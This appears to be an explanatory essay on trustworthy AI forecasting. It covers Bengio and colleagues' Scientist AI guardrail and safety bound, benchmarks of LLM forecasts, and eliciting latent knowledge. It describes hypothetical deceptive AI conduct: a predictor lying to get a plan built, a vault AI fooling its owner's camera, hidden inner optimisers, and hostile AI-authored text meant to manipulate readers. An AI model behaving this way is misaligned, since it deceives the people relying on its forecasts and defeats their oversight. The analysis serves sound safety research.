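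Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn about the pumps themselves because one fact can explain many records. Unreliable pumps would explain the complaints, the repair bills and perhaps the brochure's defensive tone. But for most claims, the data never directly shows whether they are true, so the variable named "the pumps are reliable" might end up tracking what well-informed people say about the pumps. Bengio and colleagues treat the intended meaning as an assumption that developers should test, for instance by checking whether answers stay the same when someone rephrases or translates the question.

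### A target that doesn't depend on the council

Scientist AI's training target is a *Bayesian posterior*. A prior first assigns a probability to every possible causal model of the world, favouring models with short descriptions. The calculation then raises the probability of models that explain the data well and lowers that of the others. The posterior probability that plan A succeeds is the average of the models' predictions, weighted by these updated probabilities.

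The target depends only on the prior and a fixed dataset. If the data supports 0.5 for plan A, the target is 0.5 whether or not the city builds it. This addresses the original difficulty with the rejected plan, since its forecast has a target even though the plan will never have an outcome. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if it reports the posterior regardless of the effects of reporting it, so an honest predictor can still be wrong if the data is poor.

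Nobody can calculate this posterior for a realistic set of questions, so developers would have to train a network to approximate it. The approximation could be worst for questions that have no outcomes to compare it with.

Training must also be consequence-invariant, so developers can't reward a predictor for the effects of its deployed answers or choose between saved versions of the network by their accuracy after deployment. The second restriction rules out the selection across a hundred councils that favoured the dishonest version. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of actions, including its own announcements.

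Bengio and colleagues state a formal version of this rule using symmetry. If possible futures are relabelled without changing the past or any prior probabilities, a consequence-invariant training process must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. The process therefore can't favour one of two equally probable futures.

In one example, a number moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor announces the probability of a step to the right, and any announcement between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the true probability. The predictor could therefore guide the number while making only accurate forecasts. To guide it towards +5, the predictor would announce a probability above 0.5 whenever the number was below 5. But left and right are symmetrical here, so a predictor that respects the symmetry and pushes the number right at +3 must push it left equally hard at −3. It therefore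 can't guide the number to +5 from every position.

This protection is incomplete, because a predictor could still guide the number to zero, a target that is itself symmetrical. The real world also has fewer symmetries than a number line. For example, a city's flooded and dry futures are not symmetrical. The paper requires this symmetry only of the training process, since an imperfect predictor will almost certainly violate it through ordinary errors. It also acknowledges that it would be hard to confirm through outside tests that a process meets the requirement.

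### The guardrail

The predictor doesn't decide which answers to release or which actions to allow. Ordinary software does this, using the predictor as a *guardrail*. People first describe a harmful event, such as a flood that kills someone. The predictor then estimates the probability of that event if the software goes ahead, *h*₁, and if it holds back, *h*₀. The guardrail calculates the difference in log-odds,

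Δ = ln(*h*₁ / (1 − *h*₁)) − ln(*h*₀ / (1 − *h*₀)),

and blocks the answer or action if Δ reaches a preset threshold.

Δ is about 0.18 if going ahead raises the probability of harm from 1% to 1.2%, but only 0.008 if it raises the probability from 50% to 50.2%. For rare harms, the guardrail depends on the proportional increase in risk, so it is strict about disasters that are unlikely to begin with.

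Small risks can still add up. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, and the software allows a hundred actions that each raise the log-odds of the same disaster by 0.05. If these effects add, the probability of disaster rises from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a further condition, that a guardrail with the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable over the whole period of use. Developers would have to check this for each application or set a limit on total risk.

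The guardrail also relies on the assumption that withholding a prediction is safe. If it withheld a flood forecast from the council before a very wet winter, people could die as a result. According to the paper, such cases need separate analysis.

### The 2026 safety bound

Even if the training target is honest, training might stop at a network that differs from it in a harmful way. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the specified harm above a set limit. The probabilities in this definition come from the posterior, so a hazard that the data doesn't reveal would not count.

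The argument groups all possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any loss level among randomly initialised networks. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply the share at any level. Then, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, for example, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

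The proof is short. At each loss level, the share of dangerous predictors starts at no more than *R*, and training multiplies it by no more than *C*. The probability at every level is therefore at most *C* × *R*, and so is the average over all levels. Showing that *C* and *R* are small is the difficult part, and the theorem doesn't do it.

| Statement | Status in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the model |
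| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R* | Proved, provided that *C* is finite |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every loss level (*R* is small) | Supported by informal and geometric arguments |
| Training doesn't concentrate on them (*C* is small) | Supported by the lack of any direct reward for harmful effects |
| The guardrail would be adequate if it had the exact posterior | Assumed |
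| The training data and prior are not designed to cause harm | Assumed |

The case for a small *R* is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users over 100 critical turns each, so the guardrail would have to miss the danger 10,000 times. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

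But the mistakes might share a cause. If one network in a hundred generally underestimated the harm done by flattery, it might make all 10,000 mistakes, and the relevant share would be about 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that their figure only illustrates the scale. They also argue that such a broad error would usually raise the training loss, but that alone doesn't lower the simple bound, because *R* is the largest share at any loss level, including high ones. A more detailed bound in their appendix gives less weight to loss levels that training is unlikely to reach, so that bound would help if training reliably moved away from such errors.

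The argument for a small *C* is that training does not directly select for dangerous predictors. It could select for them by accident if a feature that helps training is also correlated with harmful errors. Developers could look for such features among predictors with similar losses, and finding a strong correlation would count against the argument.

Researchers can't calculate either number directly. They could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors at one loss level, but failing to find any would prove little. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so researchers would learn hardly anything about the levels that matter most by sampling them.

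The paper also offers a simpler result that makes no assumption about how small *C* is. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the posterior, and the system is then as safe as a guardrail that uses the posterior. This result applies only in the limit, and real training stops earlier.

### Objections and replies

An inner optimiser is a serious challenge to the argument because it would be a shared cause that makes many predictions err in the same direction. It could answer ordinary questions accurately and understate harm only when that served its goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a predictor would depart from the posterior on safety questions, so training must include enough of them, and that nothing in training rewards it for achieving its goal. They also want the predictor to explain its reasoning through explicit statements that it must rate consistently. They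 concede that this doesn't fully reveal latent knowledge and that an optimiser could still be hidden in the network's weights.

Their reply is strongest against the idea that training would actively create a deceptive predictor. It is weaker against the possibility that one arises by accident and performs well on every question whose answer the developers can check. To penalise such a predictor, the training loss would have to detect that its predictions differ from a posterior that nobody can calculate.

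Another worry is that a predictor could have an incentive to shape the data used to train later versions. The design allows developers to record what happened after the city built plan B and add it to the next version's training data. Bengio and colleagues argue that this creates no such incentive, because the current version gains nothing from data that only a later version will use. The next version would also treat the result as evidence to explain, like any other record.

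This holds for a single training run, but developers compare designs, abandon disappointing ones and start again, often after seeing how their systems performed in use. If systems with more predictable clients look more accurate, developers will keep those designs. Population-based training produced cheating in much the same way, though no individual learner had a reason to cheat. A developer would therefore have to apply the rule to the whole research programme. A market in which customers choose forecasters by their records would be even harder to control.

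There can also be several forecasts that would each come true if announced, and the design leaves the choice among them to software outside the predictor. Heitzig thinks such choices could plausibly lead a system to develop hidden goals, including a preference for worlds that are easier to predict. He therefore wants to remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities that a fixed rule determines. Training would then reward the underlying network only for accuracy, as long as it never adjusts the network according to which set the rule selects. Software that picks a single forecast, by contrast, would still steer events. If it picks the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm, its designers have decided what counts as harm, and errors in the predictor's risk estimates can still change which forecast it picks.

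Hudson doubts the whole strategy. Hudson argues that a system with beliefs but no goals would be fine in principle, but that nobody knows whether one is possible or how to create it. Any process that selects systems for good behaviour also selects agents that imitate it. Hudson would therefore rather assume that developers will work with agents, and give those agents incentives that make honesty their best policy.

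Bengio and colleagues argue that a successful imitator would be rare and that nothing in their training would favour it, though they don't claim that imitation is impossible. Whether this answers Hudson depends on *R* and *C*, which nobody has measured. The two strategies are also difficult to combine, because zero-sum training on live decisions would adjust the predictors according to what happened after people used their forecasts, and consequence-invariant training rules that out. A developer could use zero-sum training on simulated decisions, but would have to choose between the two approaches for real ones.

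Scientist AI may also struggle to compete with ordinary AI agents, which can run experiments, use tools and learn from the results. Bengio and colleagues would put these abilities in the surrounding software and have the predictor check each step, but their argument doesn't cover the safety of an agent built this way. It also excludes deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by missing data, and interactions between several predictors.

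### What exists so far

The 2026 safety argument sets out requirements for a predictor but includes no experiments. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, and it hopes to eventually build a new model that could replace today's chatbots.

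A guardrail would be useful even if the full design never worked, but it would not necessarily test the central idea. The full predictor is not supposed to start from an existing language model, because such models have already learned to imitate people, so it gives up the easiest source of knowledge about the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest an easier experiment, in which developers fine-tune an existing language model with the new objective on data that separates claims from facts. An improvement in safety or reasoning would support the approach, though any human drives the model had already learned might remain after fine-tuning.

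## How well present AI systems predict the results of actions

Nobody has yet built the full predictor that LawZero is designing, so a council that wanted forecasts today would have to ask an existing language model. The council could ask about something that neither it nor the model controls, such as how wet the next few winters will be. It could ask about the effect of an intervention, such as how many homes plan A would save from flooding. Or it could ask which plan is more likely to work. Most tests have used the first kind of question, and a good record on those doesn't show that a model can judge plans.

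A forecaster can predict events well by assuming that trends will continue and that things will happen about as often as they used to. But the effect of a plan is the difference between two futures, only one of which will happen. If nobody has built anything like plan A on this river, the forecaster may have no past frequency to start from.

The usual scores also barely measure whether a forecaster can tell two plans apart. Suppose a model gives plans A and B the same 0.375 chance of success, halfway between the true values. Under the quadratic rule, this worsens its score by only about 0.016 points per forecast compared with reporting the exact probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* estimated that language models were improving by about that much each year. Yet the model's forecasts would not help the council choose between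 the plans. A model that reported 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B would score worse, but the council could use its forecasts to pick the right plan.

### Forecasting events

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It asks only about events that haven't happened yet, because a model might have seen the answers to questions about the past in its training data or might find them in a web search. Some of the questions come from templates filled with public data, such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often require judgment about one-off events.

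When GPT-4.5 was the best model on ForecastBench, its average quadratic penalty was 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. A later update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extrapolated that models would catch up in November 2026. In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the best AI's penalty on market questions at 0.059, against about 0.039 for superforecasters. Models seem to have caught up by July, when the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which combines several models with a web search, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

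The comparison is weakest on the human side. The superforecasters last answered in 2024, and the newest models have answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest here, but the institute itself says that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

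The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. The bot team had trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so the choice of system matters a lot.

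In late August 2026, a bot was in first place in a separate Metaculus contest with many more human entrants. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialised systems.

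On its market questions, ForecastBench gives each system the current market price, which already combines what many traders know, so a system can score well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given and that none had reliably beaten it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, reaches a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of the benchmark. It also finds that superforecasters added at least ten times as much information beyond the price as the models did, though it had only one round of human forecasts. There is no market on plan A, so the council would have to rely on whatever the model can add by itself.

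The questions also aren't much like the council's. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes ForecastBench for including questions about professional chess players' ratings, and Metaculus's series for bots for including questions about podcast rankings.

### Forecasting what an intervention changes

Experiments offer a better test, because a control group shows what would have happened without the intervention. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 measured effects. They asked GPT-4 to simulate how such people would respond to the material in each experiment, and predicted the effects from the simulated answers. The predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters.

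A high correlation means that larger predicted effects go with larger real ones, but the predicted sizes can still be wrong. A model that doubled every effect would have a perfect correlation. A correlation across many experiments can also be high because the model predicts which topics people are easily swayed on, even if it can't predict which of two messages on one topic works better. The council needs the second kind of prediction, which compares options on the same topic.

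Models also matched or outperformed human experts in other early comparisons. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. In neuroscience, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 200 cases written by experts and 100 written by GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*, the models were right 81.4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists.

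Field experiments measure what people do, rather than what they say, which is mostly what survey experiments measure. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers, with 78% accuracy. The models were less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Some of their overall accuracy may come from memorization, because well-known papers are the most likely to be in a model's training data.

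Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, took care to ensure that models could not simply recall published results. Economists often register the plan of an experiment publicly before they run it. Vivalt gave these plans to models without web access and asked them to forecast the size of each effect. All the results came out in 2026, after each model's knowledge cut-off. The full set has 1,459 effects from 36 papers, but the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast only the 862 effects from the 21 papers released since May.

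Vivalt measured the errors in standard deviations so that different outcomes could be compared. On a school test where marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, Astra's median error of 0.053 would be less than one point. The table gives the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. Its last column subtracts the error from chance variation in the experiments, and covers only the 538 effects for which this was possible.

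| Forecast | Average squared error | With chance variation subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| GPT-5.1 (an older model) | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| No effect | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

Astra removed about 62% of the error that comes from assuming that nothing works, which is impressive for a model that has seen only the plan, but more than a third of the error remained. The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time contained it between 75% and 83% of the time for every model except GPT-5.1, for which the figure was 65%. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a council could use the width of the range to tell which forecasts to trust less.

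Vivalt didn't have human forecasters answer the same questions, so the study doesn't show whether experts would have done better. The sample also favours interventions that are easy to describe. Most of the 14,103 questions from the plans dropped out because nobody could match them to a usable result in the finished paper. Almost all the studies were randomised trials, which researchers can run on cash grants or online shops but seldom on flood defences.

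Models may do worse on questions of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?". Alexander spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute and reports that its tests about a year earlier found AI systems significantly worse at these conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute is working on a proper measurement. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Vivalt's results, because a registered plan specifies who gets what and the control group they will be compared with. To answer a question such as "if the Democrats win the election, will the stock market crash?", the model has to work out what else would be true if they won.

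Commercial forecasting services already sell answers to both kinds of question. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* sends customers to a separate tool if they control the condition, because that calls for a causal forecast. One way to make a causal forecast is to ask the question separately for each combination of relevant background facts, as the council could do for sound and weak river banks. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a human forecaster to work through but only moderately expensive to run with an AI. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but knows of no study of how well it works.

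### Ranking the options

The test most similar to the council's choice between A and B comes from AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict which method had performed better on most of the paper's benchmarks. When allowed to search for earlier papers, the model picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Its accuracy was about the same whether the older or the newer method had won, so it wasn't simply choosing the newer one.

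In the comparison with humans, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs on language-processing topics they knew, with five researchers judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the AI system was right on 29. The researchers who turned out to be best on each topic got 27. With so few pairs, the system's lead is only suggestive, since someone tossing a coin would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time. On another 35 ideas, which were unpublished and so could not have been available to any model, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

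Without fine-tuning, the leading models of the time scored around 50%, even with the same search tool. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, which is slightly too harsh. They asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed, so a model that guessed afresh each time would have scored 25%.

The improvement came from training on results alone. When the researchers instead trained GPT-4.1 on examples of its own written reasoning that had led to the right answer, it scored 48%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) confirms that fine-tuning helps, since cheap fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier ones, but it doesn't establish whether choosing ideas this way leads to better research. In both cases the models learned from large collections of comparisons whose outcomes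 were known, and no such collection exists for flood plans.

Vivalt's errors give a rough idea of how well a model might rank plans without such training. Suppose Astra's errors on two plans were independent and followed a bell curve, with the spread implied by the last column of the table. If one plan were better by 0.1 standard deviations, Astra would put it first about 72% of the time, so even small errors can put close plans in the wrong order. The real figure could well be higher, because a model that overrates one version of a scheme probably overrates the other too, which partly cancels the errors.

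### Checking whether forecasts fit together

A council can test some forecasts without waiting for outcomes, by checking whether they contradict each other. Suppose the city is certain to build either A or B. A model gives a 0.5 chance of success if the city builds A and 0.25 if the city builds B, but a 0.6 chance that whichever the city builds will succeed. These forecasts can't all be right, because the overall chance has to lie between the other two.

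A trader could turn the contradiction into money if the model had to bet at its own probabilities:

1. The trader pays 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if plan A succeeds, with a refund if the city builds B.
2. The trader pays 0.25 for a similar ticket on plan B, with a refund if the city builds A.
3. The trader sells the model, for 0.60, a ticket worth 1 if whichever plan the city builds succeeds.

If the city builds A, the trader has taken in 0.60 and spent 0.50. If the plan succeeds, the payouts on the two sides cancel, so the profit is 0.10 whether the plan works or not. If the city builds B, the profit is 0.35. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

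Detecting subtler contradictions requires also asking the model how likely the city is to build A. An overall forecast of 0.30 lies between the conditional forecasts of 0.25 and 0.5, but it implies that the city has only a 20% chance of building A. If the model puts that chance at 80%, its overall forecast should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies checks of this kind to forecasts of share prices. It prompts models for the probability that one asset's return will fall in a given range, then for the probability that two assets' returns will both fall in given ranges on the same day. The joint probabilities have to add up to the single ones. It also covers returns several years ahead, assuming the shares are still listed, so the checks include forecasts that nobody can score yet.

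A good set of forecasts must be consistent, but consistency is far from sufficient. The predictor that lies to get plan B built reports a 0.2 chance of success for A and 0.25 for B. It can also report that the city will certainly build B and that the overall chance of success is 0.25. These forecasts are consistent, so no trader could make a sure profit from them, even though the predictor is lying.

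### What no one can score

The missing results for rejected plans skew even an honest model's record. If the model overrates a bad plan, the council builds it and finds out, but if the model underrates a good one, the council rejects it and never discovers the mistake. The record therefore includes cases where the model was too optimistic but omits many where it was too pessimistic.

Predictions of rare disasters are also hard to score, because it takes many outcomes to tell which prediction is more accurate. Suppose one model estimates that a type of plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting a dam, and another estimates 1 in 10,000. The chance of seeing no burst dam in 1,000 such plans is 37% if the first estimate is right and 90% if the second is. Seeing none would therefore be only weak evidence for the second estimate, although the difference could decide whether a plan should go ahead.

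Forecasts of distant effects take a long time to check. A new system joins ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits forecasts, so its first ranking depends on questions that resolve within weeks. Flood defences may last for half a century, and a model that forecast their effects over that whole period would be out of use before anyone could score the forecast.

Simulated worlds remove all these obstacles. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) built ForecastBench-Sim on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players develop civilisations. A forecaster receives a report on the state of a game and answers questions about what will happen next. The benchmark then continues the game to produce the outcomes. It can also restart from the same point with one thing changed, so that forecasts for rejected actions can be checked too, and it can generate examples of rare events. Alexander argues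 that the results are worth taking seriously even if the game is easier than the real world, because they can show how much accuracy a model loses in moving from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones. We can only guess whether the loss would be similar in a real city, since a model can have far more complete information about the rules of Freeciv than about how contractors or river banks behave.

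### A randomised test

A direct test on real decisions would need many decision-makers, each choosing between two options and willing to accept either. Suppose 200 towns were choosing between small flood schemes of types A and B. For each town, the model and a panel of engineers would forecast the results of both schemes. The organisers would seal the forecasts so that they could not affect how closely anyone supervised a scheme. A coin toss would then decide which scheme each town built, and the organisers would score the forecasts for that scheme once its results were known.

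Choosing by coin toss makes the tested forecasts a fair sample of all the forecasts, including those for schemes that the town would otherwise have rejected. It also keeps the choice from depending on what local officials privately know. Each town builds only one scheme, so no single town would show the difference between A and B. But the organisers could compare results in the hundred towns with A and the hundred with B, and check the difference against the one the model forecast.

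With two hundred towns, if the true success rates were 0.5 and 0.25, the measured gap would typically be within about 13 percentage points of the true 25. That is precise enough to show that A is better, but not to show whether a forecast gap of 25 points was more accurate than one of 15. To test the ranking with fewer towns, the organisers could use only those where the model and the engineers preferred different schemes. They would flip a coin to decide whose advice each town followed, then compare how well the model's choices and the engineers' choices turned out.

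Vivalt's study comes close to the first version of this test, since most of its experiments assigned treatments at random and the models forecast the results without seeing them. But it lacks the human panel, and nobody was choosing between the options. Even the full test could cover only choices that people are willing to make at random.

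## Whether the human can tell what a forecast means

People score a forecast, even in a randomised trial, by comparing it with what somebody later observes. A forecast that a river gauge will stay low is therefore scored as correct even if the gauge stays low because builders broke it. A council can choose badly if it mistakes an honest, accurate forecast of the gauge reading for a forecast of flooding.

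### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard example. An AI runs the security system of a vault that holds a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow everything the machinery does. Given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, a predictor generates the footage that would come next. The AI then searches for a sequence whose predicted footage people would like.

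Some action sequences keep thieves out. Others let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted footage is correct in all these cases and looks equally good. A search through enough sequences may well pick one that fools the camera, even if nobody built the system to deceive.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. This is latent knowledge, and the owner would reject the plan if they had it too. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on the owner adding sensors faster than the owner's AI finds ways around them. They want to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there and get an answer that uses what it knows.

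### Two ways to answer the same question

Developers could attach a *reporter* to the predictor, an extra output that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Training might produce either of two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds where the diamond ended up and reports "in the thief's bag". A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the footage.

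| What happens | What people conclude from the footage | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| An expert swaps it for a fake | It is there | No | Yes |

Only the third case can distinguish the two reporters, because both get perfect scores on the others, but people can't label it correctly because the fake fools them too. Mistakes in the labels make things worse, since a human simulator copies the mistakes and scores higher than a reporter that gives true answers.

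It is reasonable to hope that a human could tell what a forecast means. The predictor already has to understand the situation, so translating that understanding into terms a human can follow may be the easiest thing to learn. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible but look for a method that doesn't depend on it.

One idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers check only 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates these observers gets the case wrong, but one that imitates an observer who checks all hundred gets it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

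AI assistants could teach people more physics, but a neural network may learn a fact from data with much less computation than anyone would need to discover and explain it. The predictor could therefore still use facts that the people checking its forecasts haven't learned. Even if people tried to adopt the predictor's whole model of the world, they might find nothing in it that corresponds to "diamond". *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

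Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe a single plausible case in which it fails. Their arguments therefore don't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Measuring that would be hard because it requires answers that people don't have.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Suppose an evaluator rewards the answers it believes, and is right about every training case but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method doesn't favor any of the models that perform optimally on the training cases over the others, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every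 model that performs optimally under all conditions imitates the evaluator.

The impossibility result only rules out certainty. Real training methods favour some models over others, and may favour honest ones. The theorem also covers only methods that judge a model by its behaviour, so developers could still examine its internals. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, which excludes the case of a predictor with no concept of a diamond.

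### Research in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work uses models in which researchers have planted a secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The techniques that best helped an auditor guess the secrets needed no access to the models' internals. *MechELK* (2026) tests its method partly on models that researchers had trained to give wrong answers to factual questions while retaining the right ones.

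Other researchers read a model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it works. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take in activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on model-auditing tests. They are the closest thing so far to the reporter in the vault, so a council would want to know how they fail. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied models that play a game in which they must not say a secret word. Training an oracle on such a model's activations was meant to make it better at reading that model, but could make it unable to detect particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that signs of uncertainty in the activations don't show up in the oracle's stated confidence.

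Asking the model directly works better than these results might suggest, at least when the model isn't hiding anything. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred what models believed from many of their responses. For the best models, a single stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of the inferred belief, though it did much worse for weak models. A council that asks a strong model for one number would therefore learn most of what it could learn from further questions. But a human simulator's stated probability could easily match its inferred belief too, because all its responses would express the same mistaken human belief.

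Models are less reliable when they describe themselves. Blandfort and Pawar found that self-assessments carry some information about a model's behaviour, but the direction of the relationship varies from model to model, which suggests that the information is distorted when the model reports it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a separate honest persona to review what the main model has done. The persona sometimes writes an accurate review and then gives the wrong pass or fail verdict, so a council would do better to read the review than to rely on the verdict.

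Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to change what a model learns from flawed feedback. They label each training example with a description of the evaluator, including its weaknesses. When they use the trained model, they ask for answers that would satisfy a better evaluator than any in training. In one experiment, a model had to judge simple sums while its reward favoured agreeing with the user. After ordinary training, it accepted wrong answers 47.9% of the time. With the labels, the average fell to 21.6%, though the model learned to use them in only six of nine training runs. In the other experiment, the labels raised the even-handedness score of a model trained on slanted political articles from 49.8% to 64.8%. Before that training, the model scored 82.0%.

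For the vault, the label would describe an evaluator who sees everything. A model might interpret that as someone who knows the truth or as a very careful person watching the footage. We can't tell which from the addition experiments, because people already know how to add. The planted secrets have the same limitation, since researchers can check whether a method recovers them only because they already know the answers, and nobody watching the vault knows about the fake.

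### Explanations in plain language

Scientist AI would express much of its reasoning in sentences from the start, because its Explainer has to state the hidden facts that could explain an observation. The vault's owner could therefore ask whether the diamond is there, not just what somebody would say about it. Bengio and colleagues claim that this partly mitigates the problem of latent knowledge, but say the full problem is beyond their paper's scope.

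The claim has some merit. Training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so an explanation has to support its conclusion as well as sound good. Evidence of the truth can also appear in the data, as with the unreliable pumps. If the data show the diamond at a dealer's shop, a predictor that rules out its having left the vault will explain them badly.

A swap that nobody discovers leaves no such trace. Consistency checks don't help much either, because a person's beliefs can be consistent and still be wrong about the diamond. The design also allows the predictor to answer directly, without the Explainer, and Bengio and colleagues concede that some internal representations may never be expressed as statements. Developers could look for these by comparing direct forecasts of the footage with forecasts built from stated facts. If the direct forecasts were clearly more accurate, the predictor would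 be using information missing from the stated facts.

Bengio and colleagues say that their safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution, because dangerous predictors should be rare. But even without a hidden goal, a human simulator could make many harmful errors for one simple reason, which is that it would underestimate every harm that careful people would miss. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI, and Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers. The results fit Scientist AI only loosely, since its training doesn't reward answers for a judge's approval. Still, stated explanations look more like a useful aid to auditors than a way to find out everything the predictor represents.

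### Predicted text by hostile authors

The council might want more than a probability, such as the inspector's report on plan A ten years after construction. A model that predicts text will produce a report to which it assigns a high probability, and the likely author of that report may not be human. Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an article on the future of AI, and it ended by stating that an AI had written it. They also note that an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 would probably have been played by human champions, while one in 2022 would almost certainly have been played by computers. The more impressive the requested document, the more likely the model is to predict an AI author, and that AI could be hostile.

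A hostile AI that expected people to consult predictors could publish text designed to manipulate anyone who read a prediction of it. If a predictor assigns such an author a high probability and imitates it as well as it can, the prediction can be dangerous even if the hostile AI doesn't exist and the predictor isn't very intelligent.

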